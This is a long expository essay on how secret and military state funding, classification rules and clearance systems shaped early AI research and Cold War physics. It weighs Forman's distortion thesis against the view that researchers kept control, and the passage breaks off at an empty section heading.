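# How secret state funding has shaped AI research and its openness

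## What secret state funding is and how it reaches researchers

Secret state funding of research is government money for science in which the government hides its role, the results, or both. Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that tries to build machines that can do what people need intelligence to do. Since the 1940s, before the field had its name, armed forces and intelligence agencies have paid for work on machine perception, language, speech and codes, some of it in secret. Secret funding is one form of state patronage, which is funding by a government body that expects some use from the research, whether or not it directs the work. Most state patronage of AI has been public.

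Private money paid for the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College that launched AI. According to the National Research Council's *Developments in Artificial Intelligence* (1999), the Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500, and companies paid for their own staff to attend. Government funding soon far exceeded these sums, and from the 1960s through the 1990s a single Pentagon agency, DARPA, supplied most of the American support for AI research.

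### Three questions, four arrangements

Who pays for research, whether the payer is known, and whether the results may be published are separate questions, though talk of "secret military money" tends to conflate them. The Navy can fund a paper that appears in an ordinary journal, and so can the CIA, if its money passes through a foundation with an innocuous name. Four arrangements cover most of the history.

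| Arrangement | Who pays | Is the payer known? | May the results be published? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open military grant | An armed service or defence agency | Yes | Yes, as a rule |
| Classified contract | An armed service or intelligence agency | To the researcher; not always to the public | No, unless the agency releases them |
| Covert grant through a front | An intelligence agency | Not to the public, and not always to the researcher | Often yes |
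| Open research, secret application | Any funder for the research; the agency for its own use of it | Yes for the research, no for the application | Yes for the research, no for the application |

Open military support can be a grant or an unclassified contract. The Air Force paid almost the whole cost of the Logic Theorist, a 1956 program that proved theorems in logic. Its makers, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, described it at Dartmouth that summer.

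A classified contract pays for classified research, whose content may lawfully be shared only with people who have a security clearance and need to know it. In January 1966 the CIA's photo-interpretation centre awarded such a contract for a system to automatically recognise targets in photographs, as O'Connor found in *Undercover Algorithm* (2022), a history based on declassified papers.

Covert funding hides its true source from the public and sometimes from the researcher. Agencies usually send the money through a front organisation, a company or foundation that conceals their involvement. In the 1960s the King-Hurley Research Group, a CIA front, paid for early work on face recognition. Intelligence officers call people "witting" if they know which agency is behind the work and "unwitting" if they do not. Covert funding of unwitting researchers is the hardest arrangement to detect from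 the published literature, because their papers look like anyone else's.

Sometimes a secret agency uses research that others have published. The perceptron, an early learning machine developed with Navy funding, was described in a psychology journal in 1958. From 1963, the CIA's centre secretly studied it as a way to read spy photographs. The centre also took on the laboratory that had built the machine, so the same people could move from published research to secret work within a few years.

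These distinctions affect what counts as evidence that secrecy shaped research. If an open Navy grant steered a laboratory towards Navy problems, military money had that effect without any secrecy.

### The agencies

The US Navy's Office of Naval Research, founded in 1946, funds university science, much of it basic. The Department of Defense's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) was founded in 1958 and later renamed the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). Its computing office opened in 1962 and funded AI on a much larger scale than before. In 1957 the AI project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had two assistant professors, two programmers, a secretary, a keypunch machine and a room. According to the National Research Council, Project MAC, MIT's ARPA-funded work on shared computing, had an annual budget of $2.3 million, and roughly a third of it went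 to AI. Neither ARPA nor the naval office is an intelligence agency, though both can sponsor classified work.

The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) gathers intelligence abroad and writes assessments for the president. It had no photo interpreters before 1952, according to the CIA's *The Role of Imagery Exploitation in Fulfilling the Intelligence Objectives*. That year it hired Arthur Lundahl from the Navy, and his group grew into the National Photographic Interpretation Center, named in January 1961. The group had too much film to interpret. In August 1960, the first successful CORONA spy satellite photographed more Soviet territory than all 28 earlier flights by U-2 spy planes, though far less sharply. O'Connor writes that by October, Lundahl was asking for equipment that could tell man-made features from natural ones.

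The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Department of Defense since 1952, intercepts communications and makes and breaks codes. It also has a defensive role. Edwards's *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that a policy President Trump signed in June 2026 designates the NSA's director as national manager for the government's national security systems. The NSA also buys outside research, and the U.S. Senate's *Senate Report 119-51* describes a bill that would strengthen the director's authority to make agreements for basic, applied and advanced research. Some of the agency's mathematics comes from the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit that works for the government and has had a code research centre in Princeton since the late 1950s.

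Funding from an intelligence agency does not by itself make a project covert or classified. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) follows DARPA's model for the intelligence agencies, and much of what it sponsors is public. For example, IARPA (2026) published five AI-focused research programmes in April, after introducing them to prospective bidders in January.

The Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) is Britain's counterpart to the NSA and the successor to the wartime codebreakers of Bletchley Park. It intercepts foreign communications, protects British ones, and employs its own mathematicians for both.

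### How information becomes classified

The US system for classifying information is based largely on presidential orders. Franklin Roosevelt issued the first in 1940, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Classification Policy and Procedure*. The current rules are in *Executive Order 13526*, which President Obama signed in 2009. The Information Security Oversight Office, part of the National Archives, oversees them.

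Classification starts with an official who holds "original classification authority", which comes from the president or by written delegation. The official must establish that the government owns or controls the information, or that it came from work done by or for the government. The information must also fall under one of eight headings, which include cryptology, intelligence methods, and scientific or technological matters relating to national security. Finally, the official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. The expected damage determines the level: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. If there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy, the official is supposed to leave the information unclassified.

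Most scientists who handle secrets have no such authority, but classification rules still apply to their work. A contractor or grantee who produces something that seems to need protection must guard it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. Anyone who extracts from or summarises classified documents must carry their markings into the new text and apply the longest period of secrecy among the sources. As a result, the parts of any later paper that draw on a Secret report can become Secret too. Officials can also classify a compilation of unclassified facts if the facts together reveal a connection that meets the ordinary test for secrecy.

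No one may classify information to conceal lawbreaking or error, to spare an agency embarrassment, or to restrain competition. Nor may anyone classify basic research "not clearly related to the national security", though an agency's own officials initially decide what is clearly related.

Every classification decision should also carry an end date, normally no more than 25 years away. Records of permanent historical value lose their classification automatically after 25 years, unless the agency invokes one of nine exemptions. Two of these cover information whose release would impair American code systems or weaken intelligence methods still in use. Most exempted records can stay classified for up to 50 years, but agencies can seek extensions to 75 years, or longer with the approval of an interagency panel.

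### Clearances, compartments and what a researcher may say

A clearance is a finding about a person, and researchers cannot apply for one on their own. Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues (2026), in *Personnel Vetting 101 Applicant Toolkit*, set out the sequence:

1. An agency sponsors the candidate for a post that needs access to secrets.
2. The candidate fills in a long questionnaire about their past.
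3. The agency makes an initial check and may grant an interim clearance.
4. Investigators go through records and, where the post requires it, interview the candidate.
5. An adjudicator weighs the file against 13 guidelines, which include foreign influence, finances, drug use and the handling of protected information.
6. Continuous vetting follows for as long as the person holds the post.

Candidates for a security clearance must normally be US citizens. An agency can make a limited exception for a foreigner with special expertise, but only if it can investigate the previous ten years of that person's life, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023). Premises, including university laboratories, also need clearance.

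Passing all this only makes a person eligible for access. To see a given document, the researcher must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know what is in it. Further restrictions apply to Sensitive Compartmented Information, which covers intelligence sources and methods, and to special access programmes, which cover projects that the ordinary rules seem too weak to protect. These are commonly called "compartments", and a Top Secret clearance alone does not give access to them. For an extraordinarily sensitive programme, an agency head can limit the Information Security Oversight Office's access to the office's director alone.

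The nondisclosure agreement is *Standard Form 312*. Under the regulations in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal code, government employees, contractors, licensees and grantees must sign it before they get access to classified information, except in emergencies. Signers promise not to disclose this information unless they have "officially verified" that the government has authorised the recipient to have it, or have written permission from the responsible agency. Signers who are unsure whether something is classified must check with an authorised official.

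A cleared researcher can still discuss published work and the unclassified portions of a classified document, which the agency must mark. Two colleagues on the same project can speak freely in a room approved for classified discussion, but two people with identical clearances and different projects may have no right to compare notes. Researchers also cannot lawfully use classified findings to correct open research. If a Secret report records that a published method fails on real reconnaissance film, a scientist who has read it may not tell an uncleared friend who is about to spend two years on the method. A leak does not release anyone from the promise of secrecy, because information stays classified after an unauthorised disclosure.

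Someone who thinks information is improperly classified can challenge the decision inside the system and appeal to an interagency panel. People writing for the public may have to show a paper to a government body before publishing it, a step called prepublication review. Most federally funded basic research is exempt from these controls under the fundamental research exclusion, a 1985 policy known as NSDD-189 that leaves such work unrestricted unless it is classified.

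### What survives in the record

Anyone who studies this history depends on declassification, freedom-of-information requests and lawsuits, leaks, and memoirs. Each lets through a different part of the story.

Declassified papers are released late and incomplete. The National Photographic Interpretation Center (1963) classified its technical development programme Secret, and the CIA released it some 35 years later. Lundahl's memorandum of October 1960 on recognising features by machine came out only in 2012, with parts removed. The released text of the CIA's *Report on Perceptron ((Sanitized) and Conflex (Sanitized)) Concerning Automated Image Recognition* has a gap where the name of the perceptron's originator should be, although Frank Rosenblatt had published the idea under his own name in 1958. A bundle of papers on the perceptron laboratory's help to the CIA is undated, and O'Connor can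 say only that it is most likely from 1963. O'Connor spent nearly all of a 31-year government career in this branch of intelligence, which helps him interpret the files but is also a reason to have someone else check his reading.

The Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, has forced the release of many. A 2014 request led to the release of more than 200 articles from Studies in Intelligence, the CIA's own journal, whose complete issues may still be classified. But an agency may refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists when its existence is itself secret. It may also waive the need-to-know rule for particular historians, which leaves other scholars unable to check the footnotes. Scholars face a similar difficulty in Britain. Mel Miller, reviewing a book on a Soviet defector for the journal's June 2026 issue, points out that the authorised history of MI5,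 the British domestic security service, often gives its source for the case simply as "Security Service Archives".

Some records of secret funding were destroyed. In 1973 Richard Helms, then director of the CIA, ordered the destruction of the files of MKULTRA, the agency's research programme on controlling human behaviour. Much of what historians know about it comes from financial records that survived and were found through a freedom-of-information request in 1977. Leaks include only what one person could reach and chose to take. Memoirs rely on memory, and former officials usually have to submit theirs for review.

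Even open funding is less well documented than it appears. The National Research Council drew its history of AI funding mainly from published accounts, technical literature and interviews, and made little use of the funding agencies' files. The gaps are also larger for secret work. Work on codes, for example, stays hidden longer than a Navy grant whose number was printed in a journal, so a count of surviving documents will overstate the open share of the work by an amount outsiders cannot calculate. In November 2026 the Pentagon was introducing a new system to manage its rising volume of classified material, according to Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026).

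### Three views and four tests

The first view, which historians call the distortion thesis, is that military funding turned a science towards questions it would not otherwise have favoured. Supporting this view requires an account of what would probably have happened without the money, which for AI means guessing how the field would have developed under different funders.

A rival view is that researchers largely kept control. They wrote broad proposals and used the money to work on what already interested them, mostly in the open. On this account, secret projects drew on the field's work more than they influenced its direction.

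Others hold that some of the secrecy was justified. A way of breaking a code loses its value once the other side learns of it, and some results might do harm if misused. This is a view about what governments should have done, so it can be right whether or not their money distorted the field.

The order of events matters most in determining who chose the problems. The relevant facts are whether a line of work existed before the secret sponsor arrived, who proposed it, and whether it continued after the sponsor left.

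The time between a secret discovery and the first open one is a better measure of how long knowledge was held back than the date of declassification, because outsiders may have found the same thing decades before the secret work was declassified.

Judging control of publication requires knowing who could stop a paper, by law or by threatening to cut funding, and how often anyone did. Informal pressure is also a form of control, and it leaves the fewest documents.

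Secrecy may also have let scientists try things on people that they would not have tried in public, because it hid the research from colleagues, journalists and experimental subjects who might have objected.

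## The view that military and secret money bent the field

The argument that military and secret money distorts research was first made about physics. In 1987 the historian Paul Forman published *Behind Quantum Electronics*, an article on American physics from 1940 to 1960, and later arguments about AI have much the same structure. According to a review essay in Berfrois, the word "distorting" comes from Forman, and scholars still argue over it.

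### Forman's physics

David Kaiser (2020), in *Cold War Classroom*, gives Forman's best-known figures: military sources supplied 96% of the funds for academic physics research in 1949 and 98% in 1954. The military share includes the Atomic Energy Commission because, as Kaiser explained in the accompanying lecture, that nominally civilian agency ran the nuclear weapons complex. Total spending on basic physics also rose 25-fold in the roughly 15 years from the eve of the Second World War. The military share increased even though Congress created the civilian National Science Foundation in 1950, which gave physicists another place to apply for funds.

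Forman criticised which questions physicists pursued and what they told themselves about their reasons. He did not claim that the resulting physics was false. *Device Physics vis-à-vis Fundamental Physics in Cold War America*, a 2006 article that disputes his thesis, defines it as the claim that the military alliance moved attention "from fundamental problems to devices". Weisel (2008), in *Properties and Phenomena*, summarises Forman as finding that military money and secrecy together had deeply affected quantum electronics, solid-state physics and laser research. Basic research in these fields depended on what the physicist Lee DuBridge called "the crumbs that fall from the table of a weapon development program". Forman's harshest charge was that physicists deceived themselves; he wrote that they "pretended a fundamental character to their work that it scarcely had", while their patrons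 valued it only as a means.

If money bent the field without anyone giving physicists orders, it most likely did so through selection. Glantz and Albers (1974), in *Department of Defense R & D in the University*, argued that the department designed its research programmes to meet projected military needs. An agency working this way does not have to tell anyone what to study, because it can pick the proposals that fit its plans. The winners get equipment and students, and after some years they train the next generation and referee its papers. Each of them can truthfully report that they worked on whatever they liked, even though the field has moved, so testimony from contented grant-holders cannot by itself refute the thesis.

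The laser shows how strongly military money could attract young physicists who wanted a laboratory. Physics Today's *How the military responded to the laser* quotes an observer of the time who found "scarcely an Air Force, Army [or] Navy agency" that was not supporting laser research or talking about doing so.

Patronage also affected who became a physicist and where physicists worked. According to Kaiser, 75% of the physicists who finished doctorates with Atomic Energy Commission support in 1953 took jobs with the commission. A 1951 commission memo worked out how many particle accelerators to build by dividing the number of available nuclear physicists by five, the size of an effective team. It recommended two machines a year for as long as the international situation stayed roughly the same. On this reasoning, accelerators were partly a way to keep a stock of trained people. But the machines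 were for particle physics, which is about as fundamental as physics gets, so the case fits Forman's account of military motives better than his account of a science reduced to devices.

The last step links training to standards of success, and the evidence for it is unusually good. From 1929 to 1969, doctoral students at Caltech kept a shared notebook about their oral examinations. In the 1930s, examiners asked them both to calculate and to discuss what quantum mechanics meant. By the early 1950s, students were warning each other that time spent on "paradoxes and queer logical points" was wasted. At Berkeley, the physics department denied tenure to Roland Good, who worked on the foundations of quantum field theory. His colleagues judged that the subject yielded too few thesis problems for a department with so many students.

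Kaiser accepts that something changed but rejects Forman's explanation, which he calls "dollar determinism". In lecture notes from graduate courses of the mid-1950s, he found that interpretation took up about 13% of the material in courses with about 13 students and less than 3% in courses with about 39. He also examined the problems in 33 American textbooks published between 1949 and 1978. The share that asked for an answer in words stayed at around 10% while enrolments boomed, then climbed to nearly half after enrolments collapsed around 1970. Britain and Canada had similar booms and similar textbooks. Western Europe had little enrolment pressure, and its textbooks kept their long philosophical sections.

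These comparisons come closer to a counterfactual than Forman's own argument does. They suggest that the Cold War changed physics by crowding its classrooms. A civilian patron that wanted as many physicists as quickly might have had the same effect. This weakens the claim that military money is special, though it supports the broader point that funding can change a science without anyone intending it. Daniel Kevles disputed the charge of harm more directly, replying in *Cold war and hot physics* that physics flourished under defence patronage.

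### Universities and the sea floor

In *The Cold War and American Science* (1993), Stuart Leslie shifted the argument from budgets to institutions. He studied MIT and Stanford, where the armed forces added large sums for applied and classified research to existing contracts and set up laboratories under university management. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory worked on air defence, and Stanford's Applied Electronics Laboratory worked on military communications and ways to jam them. *Science policy and the Cold War*, an essay on the book, quotes Leslie's central claim that military technologies "defined the critical problems for the postwar generation". Leslie also thought MIT's success had produced a model of engineering education built around the needs of the national security state.

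Leslie's version is stronger than Forman's in one way, because a laboratory is easier to trace than a state of mind. Historians can find out what a laboratory was for, who paid for it and where its graduates worked. But Leslie still needs to compare this with what would have happened without the money. If the university would have been far smaller without the Pentagon, it may have had no laboratory at all in place of the air-defence one, and the money would then have added military work without displacing anything. The thesis is most convincing where sponsors competed for something scarce, such as the time of a few able people.

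Naomi Oreskes argues in *Science on a Mission* (2021) that military money skewed American oceanography. The US Navy paid for most American ocean science during the Cold War because submarines hide in deep water and sonar operators have to find them there. Oreskes agrees that this funding produced a great deal of knowledge about how sound travels through the sea and what the seafloor looks like. But she argues that it also produced lasting ignorance, because oceanographers came to treat the ocean as a medium for sound and submarines and paid less attention to the life in it.

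Her subject also includes a clear example of secrecy affecting research separately from money. The Navy had helped pay for detailed depth soundings, but it classified them, which limited what other geologists could do with the data. So when Marie Tharp and Bruce Heezen published their map of the North Atlantic floor in 1957, they drew it as a landscape seen at an angle, without the contour lines that would have revealed the depths.

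### The argument reaches AI

AI seems an obvious place to look for military influence on research. Military agencies supplied about 80% of all federal research and development money in the 1950s, according to Thomas Haigh's history column *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, in Communications of the ACM. In the 1960s ARPA reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined. Most of that money went to MIT and Stanford, without formal competitive review. The National Science Foundation had no computing directorate then and made few grants for computing research, so an AI researcher whom ARPA turned down had few other sources of funding.

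The historian Paul Edwards gave the most ambitious account in *The Closed World* (1996). His title refers to a Cold War vision of the whole world as one technical system that commanders could monitor and control from a centre. People are components of such a system, taking in signals, processing them and passing on decisions much as a computer does. Edwards argued that this vision shaped both psychology and AI. In his account, the theory that the mind is an information processor seemed natural partly because the armed forces needed minds that would fit into their machinery. He thought J.C.R. Licklider, the first head of ARPA's computing office, had taken his idea of interactive computing largely from problems of military command. Under ARPA, he wrote, AI became part of the hopeless task of "enclosing the U.S. within an impenetrable bubble of high technology". His history extends to Strategic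 Computing, DARPA's 1980s programme to build intelligent military machines.

Edwards describes an influence on ideas, which is harder to demonstrate than an influence on budgets. Haigh points out that scientific and political elites of the period shared a general faith in abstraction and modelling. That faith could have produced both the funding and the theories, which would explain their resemblance even if neither caused the other.

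Philip Agre, who took his doctorate at MIT's AI laboratory in 1988 and later became a social scientist, described a different mechanism, based on the double meanings of many of AI's technical terms. To a researcher, a "plan" is a data structure, roughly a list of steps that a program works out and then follows to get from a starting state to a goal. In ordinary English, planning is what people do before a shopping trip or a battle. "Learning", "vision" and "problem-solving" also have both technical and everyday meanings. Researchers could work on the formal meaning, often with puzzles and toy blocks, and feel that they were following their own curiosity. Officials at the funding agencies could use the everyday meaning to explain to their superiors why the work mattered for defence. The two groups could do this without lying, and they seldom had to discuss what they each meant by the terms.

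Agre says this arrangement protected the laboratories, to which ARPA gave remarkably little detailed direction for more than twenty years. But he says it also narrowed what their researchers could think. They could describe any purposeful behaviour as carrying out a plan, so a colleague who doubted that people live by making plans seemed to be denying that behaviour had any order at all. Agre spent years trying to find words for an alternative that other AI researchers would understand.

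Still, he thought it unfair to say that the founders of AI had shaped their work to suit military funders, and false to say that the field was independent. The Hertz Foundation paid for his own first five years of graduate study. It existed to support military research, but knowingly gave fellowships to students who opposed militarism. If AI served the military, he wrote in a line that Haigh quotes, "it enjoyed a wildly indulgent master". But in 1975 ARPA's headquarters balked at the cost of the formal reasoning work proposed by John McCarthy's laboratory at Stanford, on the grounds that understanding mathematical proofs had little bearing on defence problems.

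Two recent writers have taken this criticism further. In a doctoral dissertation on AI's early history, Jonnie Penn objects to the phrase "good old-fashioned AI", the usual nickname for programs that manipulate symbols by rules. He argues that the affectionate phrase hides the military origins of that work and makes it look apolitical. In *Artificial Whiteness* (2020), Yarden Katz attacks the common belief that AI is a coherent force created by recent advances in data, computers and algorithms. According to Haigh, Katz's position is that the apparent technical breaks in AI's history distract from its constant service to militarism, American imperialism and capitalism.

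Katz's version lacks the baseline that Forman's argument needed, a healthy physics that military money then distorted. If AI was always an instrument of power, and the change from logical rules to neural networks counts as continuity, there was never an undistorted field to compare with the later one. His claim may still be right as a judgement on what AI has been for, but it is no longer a claim about distortion, and evidence about who chose a particular research problem could hardly count against it.

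### Seven thousand calls for proposals

Edwards, Agre and Penn mostly wrote about the Cold War. For more recent decades, the fullest evidence is in the Pentagon's grant solicitations, the public notices in which an agency describes work it hopes to fund and invites proposals. Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) studied these in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*. They began with 46,175 solicitations from the federal website grants.gov, issued between late 2007 and late 2023, and kept the 9,292 that came from the Department of Defense. They then kept only the PDF files, which left 7,187 documents. Some of the Word files they dropped contained real grant content, but most were templates or repeated what was in the PDFs.

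They used software to decide what to read. A search engine let them search by keyword and filter by date and agency. A clustering program grouped notices whose titles differed by only a few characters, often just the year, which revealed programmes that the department reissued regularly. They also sorted passages into 40 themes using a topic model, a statistical method that infers themes from words that tend to appear together. Then they read selected documents closely. Their case studies were three recurring programmes, all officially "basic research": one for university teams, one for distinguished faculty (the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship) and one for social science (Minerva). A separate search of DARPA's notices for "AI" returned 101 results, and they discussed some that explicitly mentioned battlefield use.

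Widder and colleagues conclude that the label "basic research" lets researchers comfortably think of their work as unconnected to weapons, while having to show its relevance to national security trains them to present their problems in military terms. The department defines basic research as study aimed at greater knowledge without specific applications in mind. Its 2024 notice for the Vannevar Bush fellowship quotes that definition, then immediately requires the work to relate to long-term national security needs. An Army notice for basic research on lidar, which measures distance with laser light, suggested that the results could help with "field artillery targeting". A Navy programme on AI covered basic and applied research together and hardly distinguished them. A university can depend heavily on the department, which provides 42% of Carnegie Mellon's research funding.

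They also noticed a habit of argument that they call "one small problem". An official justifies past spending on a method by praising it, then cites one way it falls short of real military conditions as a reason to offer more money to fix it. In 2011 the method was game theory, which supposedly described "emotionless geniuses" better than ordinary people with emotions. In 2021 it was reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. It had succeeded dramatically at chess and Go, but its use for practical problems was uncertain.

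Officials did not always apply this formula to AI. In 2017 and 2018 they wrote of the "crippling fragility" of deep learning, the neural-network method behind most current AI, and several notices barred applicants from using it. From about 2020 they described its spread as inevitable but listed many of the same faults. A 2020 notice cited the success of self-driving cars on American roads, although such cars were still in limited trials.

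Widder and colleagues call the relationship between researchers and military funders "mutual enlistment". Researchers adopt military problems to win grants, and officials adopt researchers' methods to make their programmes look current. The officials' borrowing is easy to see in the notices, where new techniques appeared shortly after academics had made them fashionable. In successive revisions of one 2013 social science notice, "belief formation" became "belief propagation", the name of an algorithm popular at the time. The fellowship's neuroscience section shows the military's influence on research. In 2016 it asked for brain-machine interfaces to help people recover from brain injuries, but in later years the interfaces were for connecting soldiers to AI systems.

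A notice is good evidence of what an agency wanted and of the language applicants had to respond to. Read in sequence, notices can also show which side moved first. On methods it was usually the researchers, which does not fit easily with a simple distortion thesis, in which the sponsor leads. The notices do not record who won the awards, what the winners did or whether a paragraph about artillery in a proposal had any effect on the mathematics. Agre's double-meaning words suggest that it might have had very little. Widder and colleagues call their readings indicative and say that a study of the awarded contracts would deepen them. They also chose their examples by judgement, so the paper cannot show how common the "one small problem" pattern is.

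Some evidence suggests that military funding changed the research itself. Widder and colleagues cite an earlier study, led by Sireesh Gururaja, of research on how computers handle human language. It found that the department's move from patient funding to a culture of benchmarks, in which teams compete for scores on standard tests, had significantly changed the field's direction and habits. This is an example, in one part of AI, of the last step in Forman's argument, where money changes the standards of success. A stronger test would compare ten years of publications from military-funded and civilian-funded groups of similar ability working on similar topics. Gururaja's own work had partial military support while he was writing this critique of military funding, so the military's tolerance of criticism from researchers it funds has not entirely disappeared.

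### What secrecy should add

Almost all of this evidence concerns military money that anyone could have known about. Forman's percentages do not separate secret work from open work, and the 2024 study used a public website, which would not list classified notices. But the thesis does imply that secrecy should have several effects beyond those of the money itself.

The effect of secret funding on which problems researchers choose should depend on the arrangement. Under a classified contract, the sponsor can specify the task in detail, and few outsiders can object if the task is a bad one. The sponsor should therefore steer the work more than it would under an open grant, and the work should tend to stop when the sponsor loses interest. By contrast, researchers who do not know that an agency is funding them cannot tailor their proposals to it, so the pressure that Widder and colleagues describe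 would be missing. The agency could still steer research by choosing whom its front organisation pays. If the researchers carried on as before, the money gave the agency an early view of their work but did not redirect it.

Secrecy should also slow the spread of results, even when the science is good. From 1951 to 1958, for example, the US government classified research on nuclear fusion that used magnetic fields to confine hot gas, partly because a working reactor could have made material for bombs. In 1955, Princeton theorists presented a general method for testing whether such a gas would stay confined, but only at secret meetings. They published it three years later, as Weisel recounts. The programme still made progress, since the cleared groups competed and shared results at closed conferences. But people outside lost access to the results, and the programme lost whatever help they could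 have given. Clifford Furnas, a university chancellor, told Congress in 1957 that fusion research would advance faster in the open. In AI, secrecy would do the most harm by hiding findings that a published method had failed.

Secrecy could alter a field's standards because classified work has to satisfy the client instead of a publication's referees, who may dislike the approach. If Forman was right about instrumental science, secret AI work should contain more demonstrations that please a sponsor and fewer general explanations, and its mistakes should last longer. Researchers who hope for future contracts might also hold back unclassified results.

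Finally, secrecy should weaken the resistance that open military money provokes. Leslie's account of MIT and Stanford ends with the Vietnam-era protests, which helped drive classified research off many campuses. The protesters could act because they had learned what the laboratories were doing. Secret projects escape that check, so if the thesis is right, researchers will go further in them than they would if the same money were public.

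## The view that researchers kept control and the funding was mostly open

Many scientists who took military money during the Cold War thought the arrangement favored them, and some historians agree. In their view, the armed forces wanted a supply of able people and early news of anything useful, and let researchers choose most of their problems. Most of the work was also unclassified, so secrecy could do it little harm.

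### Kevles's reply to Forman

Daniel Kevles replied to Forman in 1990 that there is no undistorted physics to compare with the real one. What physicists study always depends partly on who will pay and what equipment they can get. If electrical companies had paid for physics after 1945, it would have been slanted towards their problems.

In *Cold war and hot physics*, Kevles says that defence patronage diversified physics. From 1945 to 1957, particle physics grew alongside subjects with clear military uses, such as microelectronics. Zuoyue Wang's *The politics of big science in the Cold War* (1995) contrasts Kevles's view with Forman's. Forman thought that physicists were "far more used by rather than using American society", while Kevles thought that most of them welcomed the change and were quite happy to contribute to national security, especially once the Korean War had begun.

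Kevles's argument may also weaken the claim that physics flourished, because if there is no neutral standard for judging that it was distorted, it is not obvious what standard shows that it flourished. Historians can also compare two real histories without imagining a pure one, as Kaiser did with textbooks from different countries. But Kevles's argument does show that historians can't just assume that the physics of the 1930s was the natural state of the subject and that every later change was damage.

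How physicists used the money is better evidence for Kevles's view. By the mid-1950s Stanford had built four linear electron accelerators, all paid for by the Office of Naval Research, and Robert Hofstadter used one of them for work that won him a Nobel prize. In 1957 the Stanford group asked for a machine two miles long, estimated to cost $78 million. According to Wang, the proposal offered little justification beyond the machine's value to high-energy physics. The group sent it to the Defense Department, the Atomic Energy Commission and the National Science Foundation, but privately preferred the Navy, which tended to leave universities more autonomy. Scientists complained of red tape and micromanagement at the Atomic Energy Commission, which Forman's figures also count as military, so "military money" came from patrons who behaved quite differently. Even so, the Stanford physicist Wolfgang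 Panofsky worried that "the great men in Washington" were making decisions "without consulting the victims".

Gravity was an even less likely subject for military funding, but in the late 1950s and 1960s Robert Dicke's group at Princeton ran speculative experiments on it with support from military agencies. *Robert Dicke and the naissance of experimental gravity physics, 1957-1967* (2016) offers a guess at the funders' reasons: the work was mostly cheap, could do no harm, might one day be useful, and kept them in touch with people whose advice they might want. That fits the Atomic Energy Commission's practice of building accelerators partly to maintain a supply of trained physicists. Funders who want access to scientists have less need to control what those scientists study.

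Even people who built devices for the armed forces could pursue other interests. *Device Physics vis-à-vis Fundamental Physics in Cold War America* describes one of them, Marlan Scully, who worked on the foundations of physics and on applications at the same time, with each informing the other. According to Physics Today's *cold war science*, the Office of Naval Research spent half of its research and development money on nonmilitary research, mostly at universities. But Audra Wolfe, in *Defending Cold War Science*, objects that most military money came with conditions, even when the patron was not closely involved.

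The historian Roger Geiger put the case more cautiously than Kevles. He wrote, in a passage quoted by Weisel, that "the interests of patrons and those of scientists largely coincided", at least until the funding crisis of the late 1960s. Weisel's own history of plasma physics, the study of very hot ionised gas, partly supports this, because research aimed at fusion power often led the basic science too. However, Weisel found that the physicists' idea of basic research narrowed in the 1970s, when fusion budgets rose and managers pressed for a working reactor. The interests Geiger described may therefore have coincided only while patrons were not pressing for quick results.

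### How ARPA paid for AI

Researchers were working on AI questions before the field had a large military funder. Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories published plans for a chess-playing computer in 1950, and Nathaniel Rochester, an IBM engineer, helped to propose the Dartmouth workshop. Private funding also came with some pressure. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), an official at the Rockefeller Foundation, which funded the workshop, was sceptical of the proposal and pushed John McCarthy and Shannon to invite a wider range of people.

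The first military money for AI came with little interference. At Carnegie Tech, later Carnegie Mellon University, the Air Force and the Navy paid for most of Newell and Simon's work. Newell later stressed that the work reflected the agenda of the business school where they did it, which wanted formal models of how people make decisions. At MIT, McCarthy and Marvin Minsky got their start in 1957 through a spoken agreement with Jerome Wiesner, who ran a military-funded electronics laboratory. Wiesner gave them a room and some staff, and they promised to help supervise six mathematics students.

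ARPA's computing office, the Information Processing Techniques Office, kept this informality but gave far larger sums. Its first director, Licklider, had been on MIT's faculty and came to ARPA from a military contractor. Under an approach often called funding people rather than projects, the director would choose an institution whose leaders he trusted and agree on a large grant. Referees did not rank the plan against rival plans, and the laboratory did not have to promise specific results. Its leaders then decided how to spend the money. Newell recalled that ARPA built up the subject "in whatever fashion we thought best".

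Licklider told the Pentagon that AI was a key to advanced command and control, the systems through which commanders direct their forces. But he and his successors, Ivan Sutherland and Robert Taylor, funded it under much broader headings: problem solving, language, pattern recognition, theorem proving and graphics. These headings were so broad that, for the first 10 to 15 years, McCarthy, Minsky and Newell could regard their laboratories' research as "essentially unfettered by immediate applications", in the National Research Council's words.

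ARPA put much of its AI money inside larger computing programmes, so it is hard to determine exactly how much AI received. Project MAC's budget suggests about $770,000 a year for AI at MIT, with few specific objectives. McCarthy moved to Stanford and founded a laboratory, and in 1965 ARPA raised Stanford's allocation enough to pay for better computers and five major team projects. Carnegie took longer to receive comparable support but had substantial ARPA funding by the 1970s. Newell wrote that nothing like this funding "had been in our wildest imaginings". AI at Carnegie outgrew the business school and became part of a separate computer science department.

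The results were public. NASA and then ARPA funded DENDRAL, a Stanford program begun in 1965 that worked out molecular structures from laboratory measurements, and its developers reported it in chemistry journals. McCarthy, who believed that science should be international, visited the Soviet Union five times in the 1960s, according to Haigh's column in Communications of the ACM. The head of a secret weapons laboratory probably would not have done the same. Minsky's group at MIT worked behind locked doors and barricades for a time, but this was to keep out antiwar protesters. Minsky reportedly said that money from the Commerce or Education Department would have been more corrosive to the intellect than money from Defense.

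Minsky had an obvious interest in saying so, but the order of events supports him on who chose the problems, the first of the tests set out earlier. Researchers were already working on theorem proving, chess and the simulation of human thought before ARPA's computing office opened.

### Was AI a special case?

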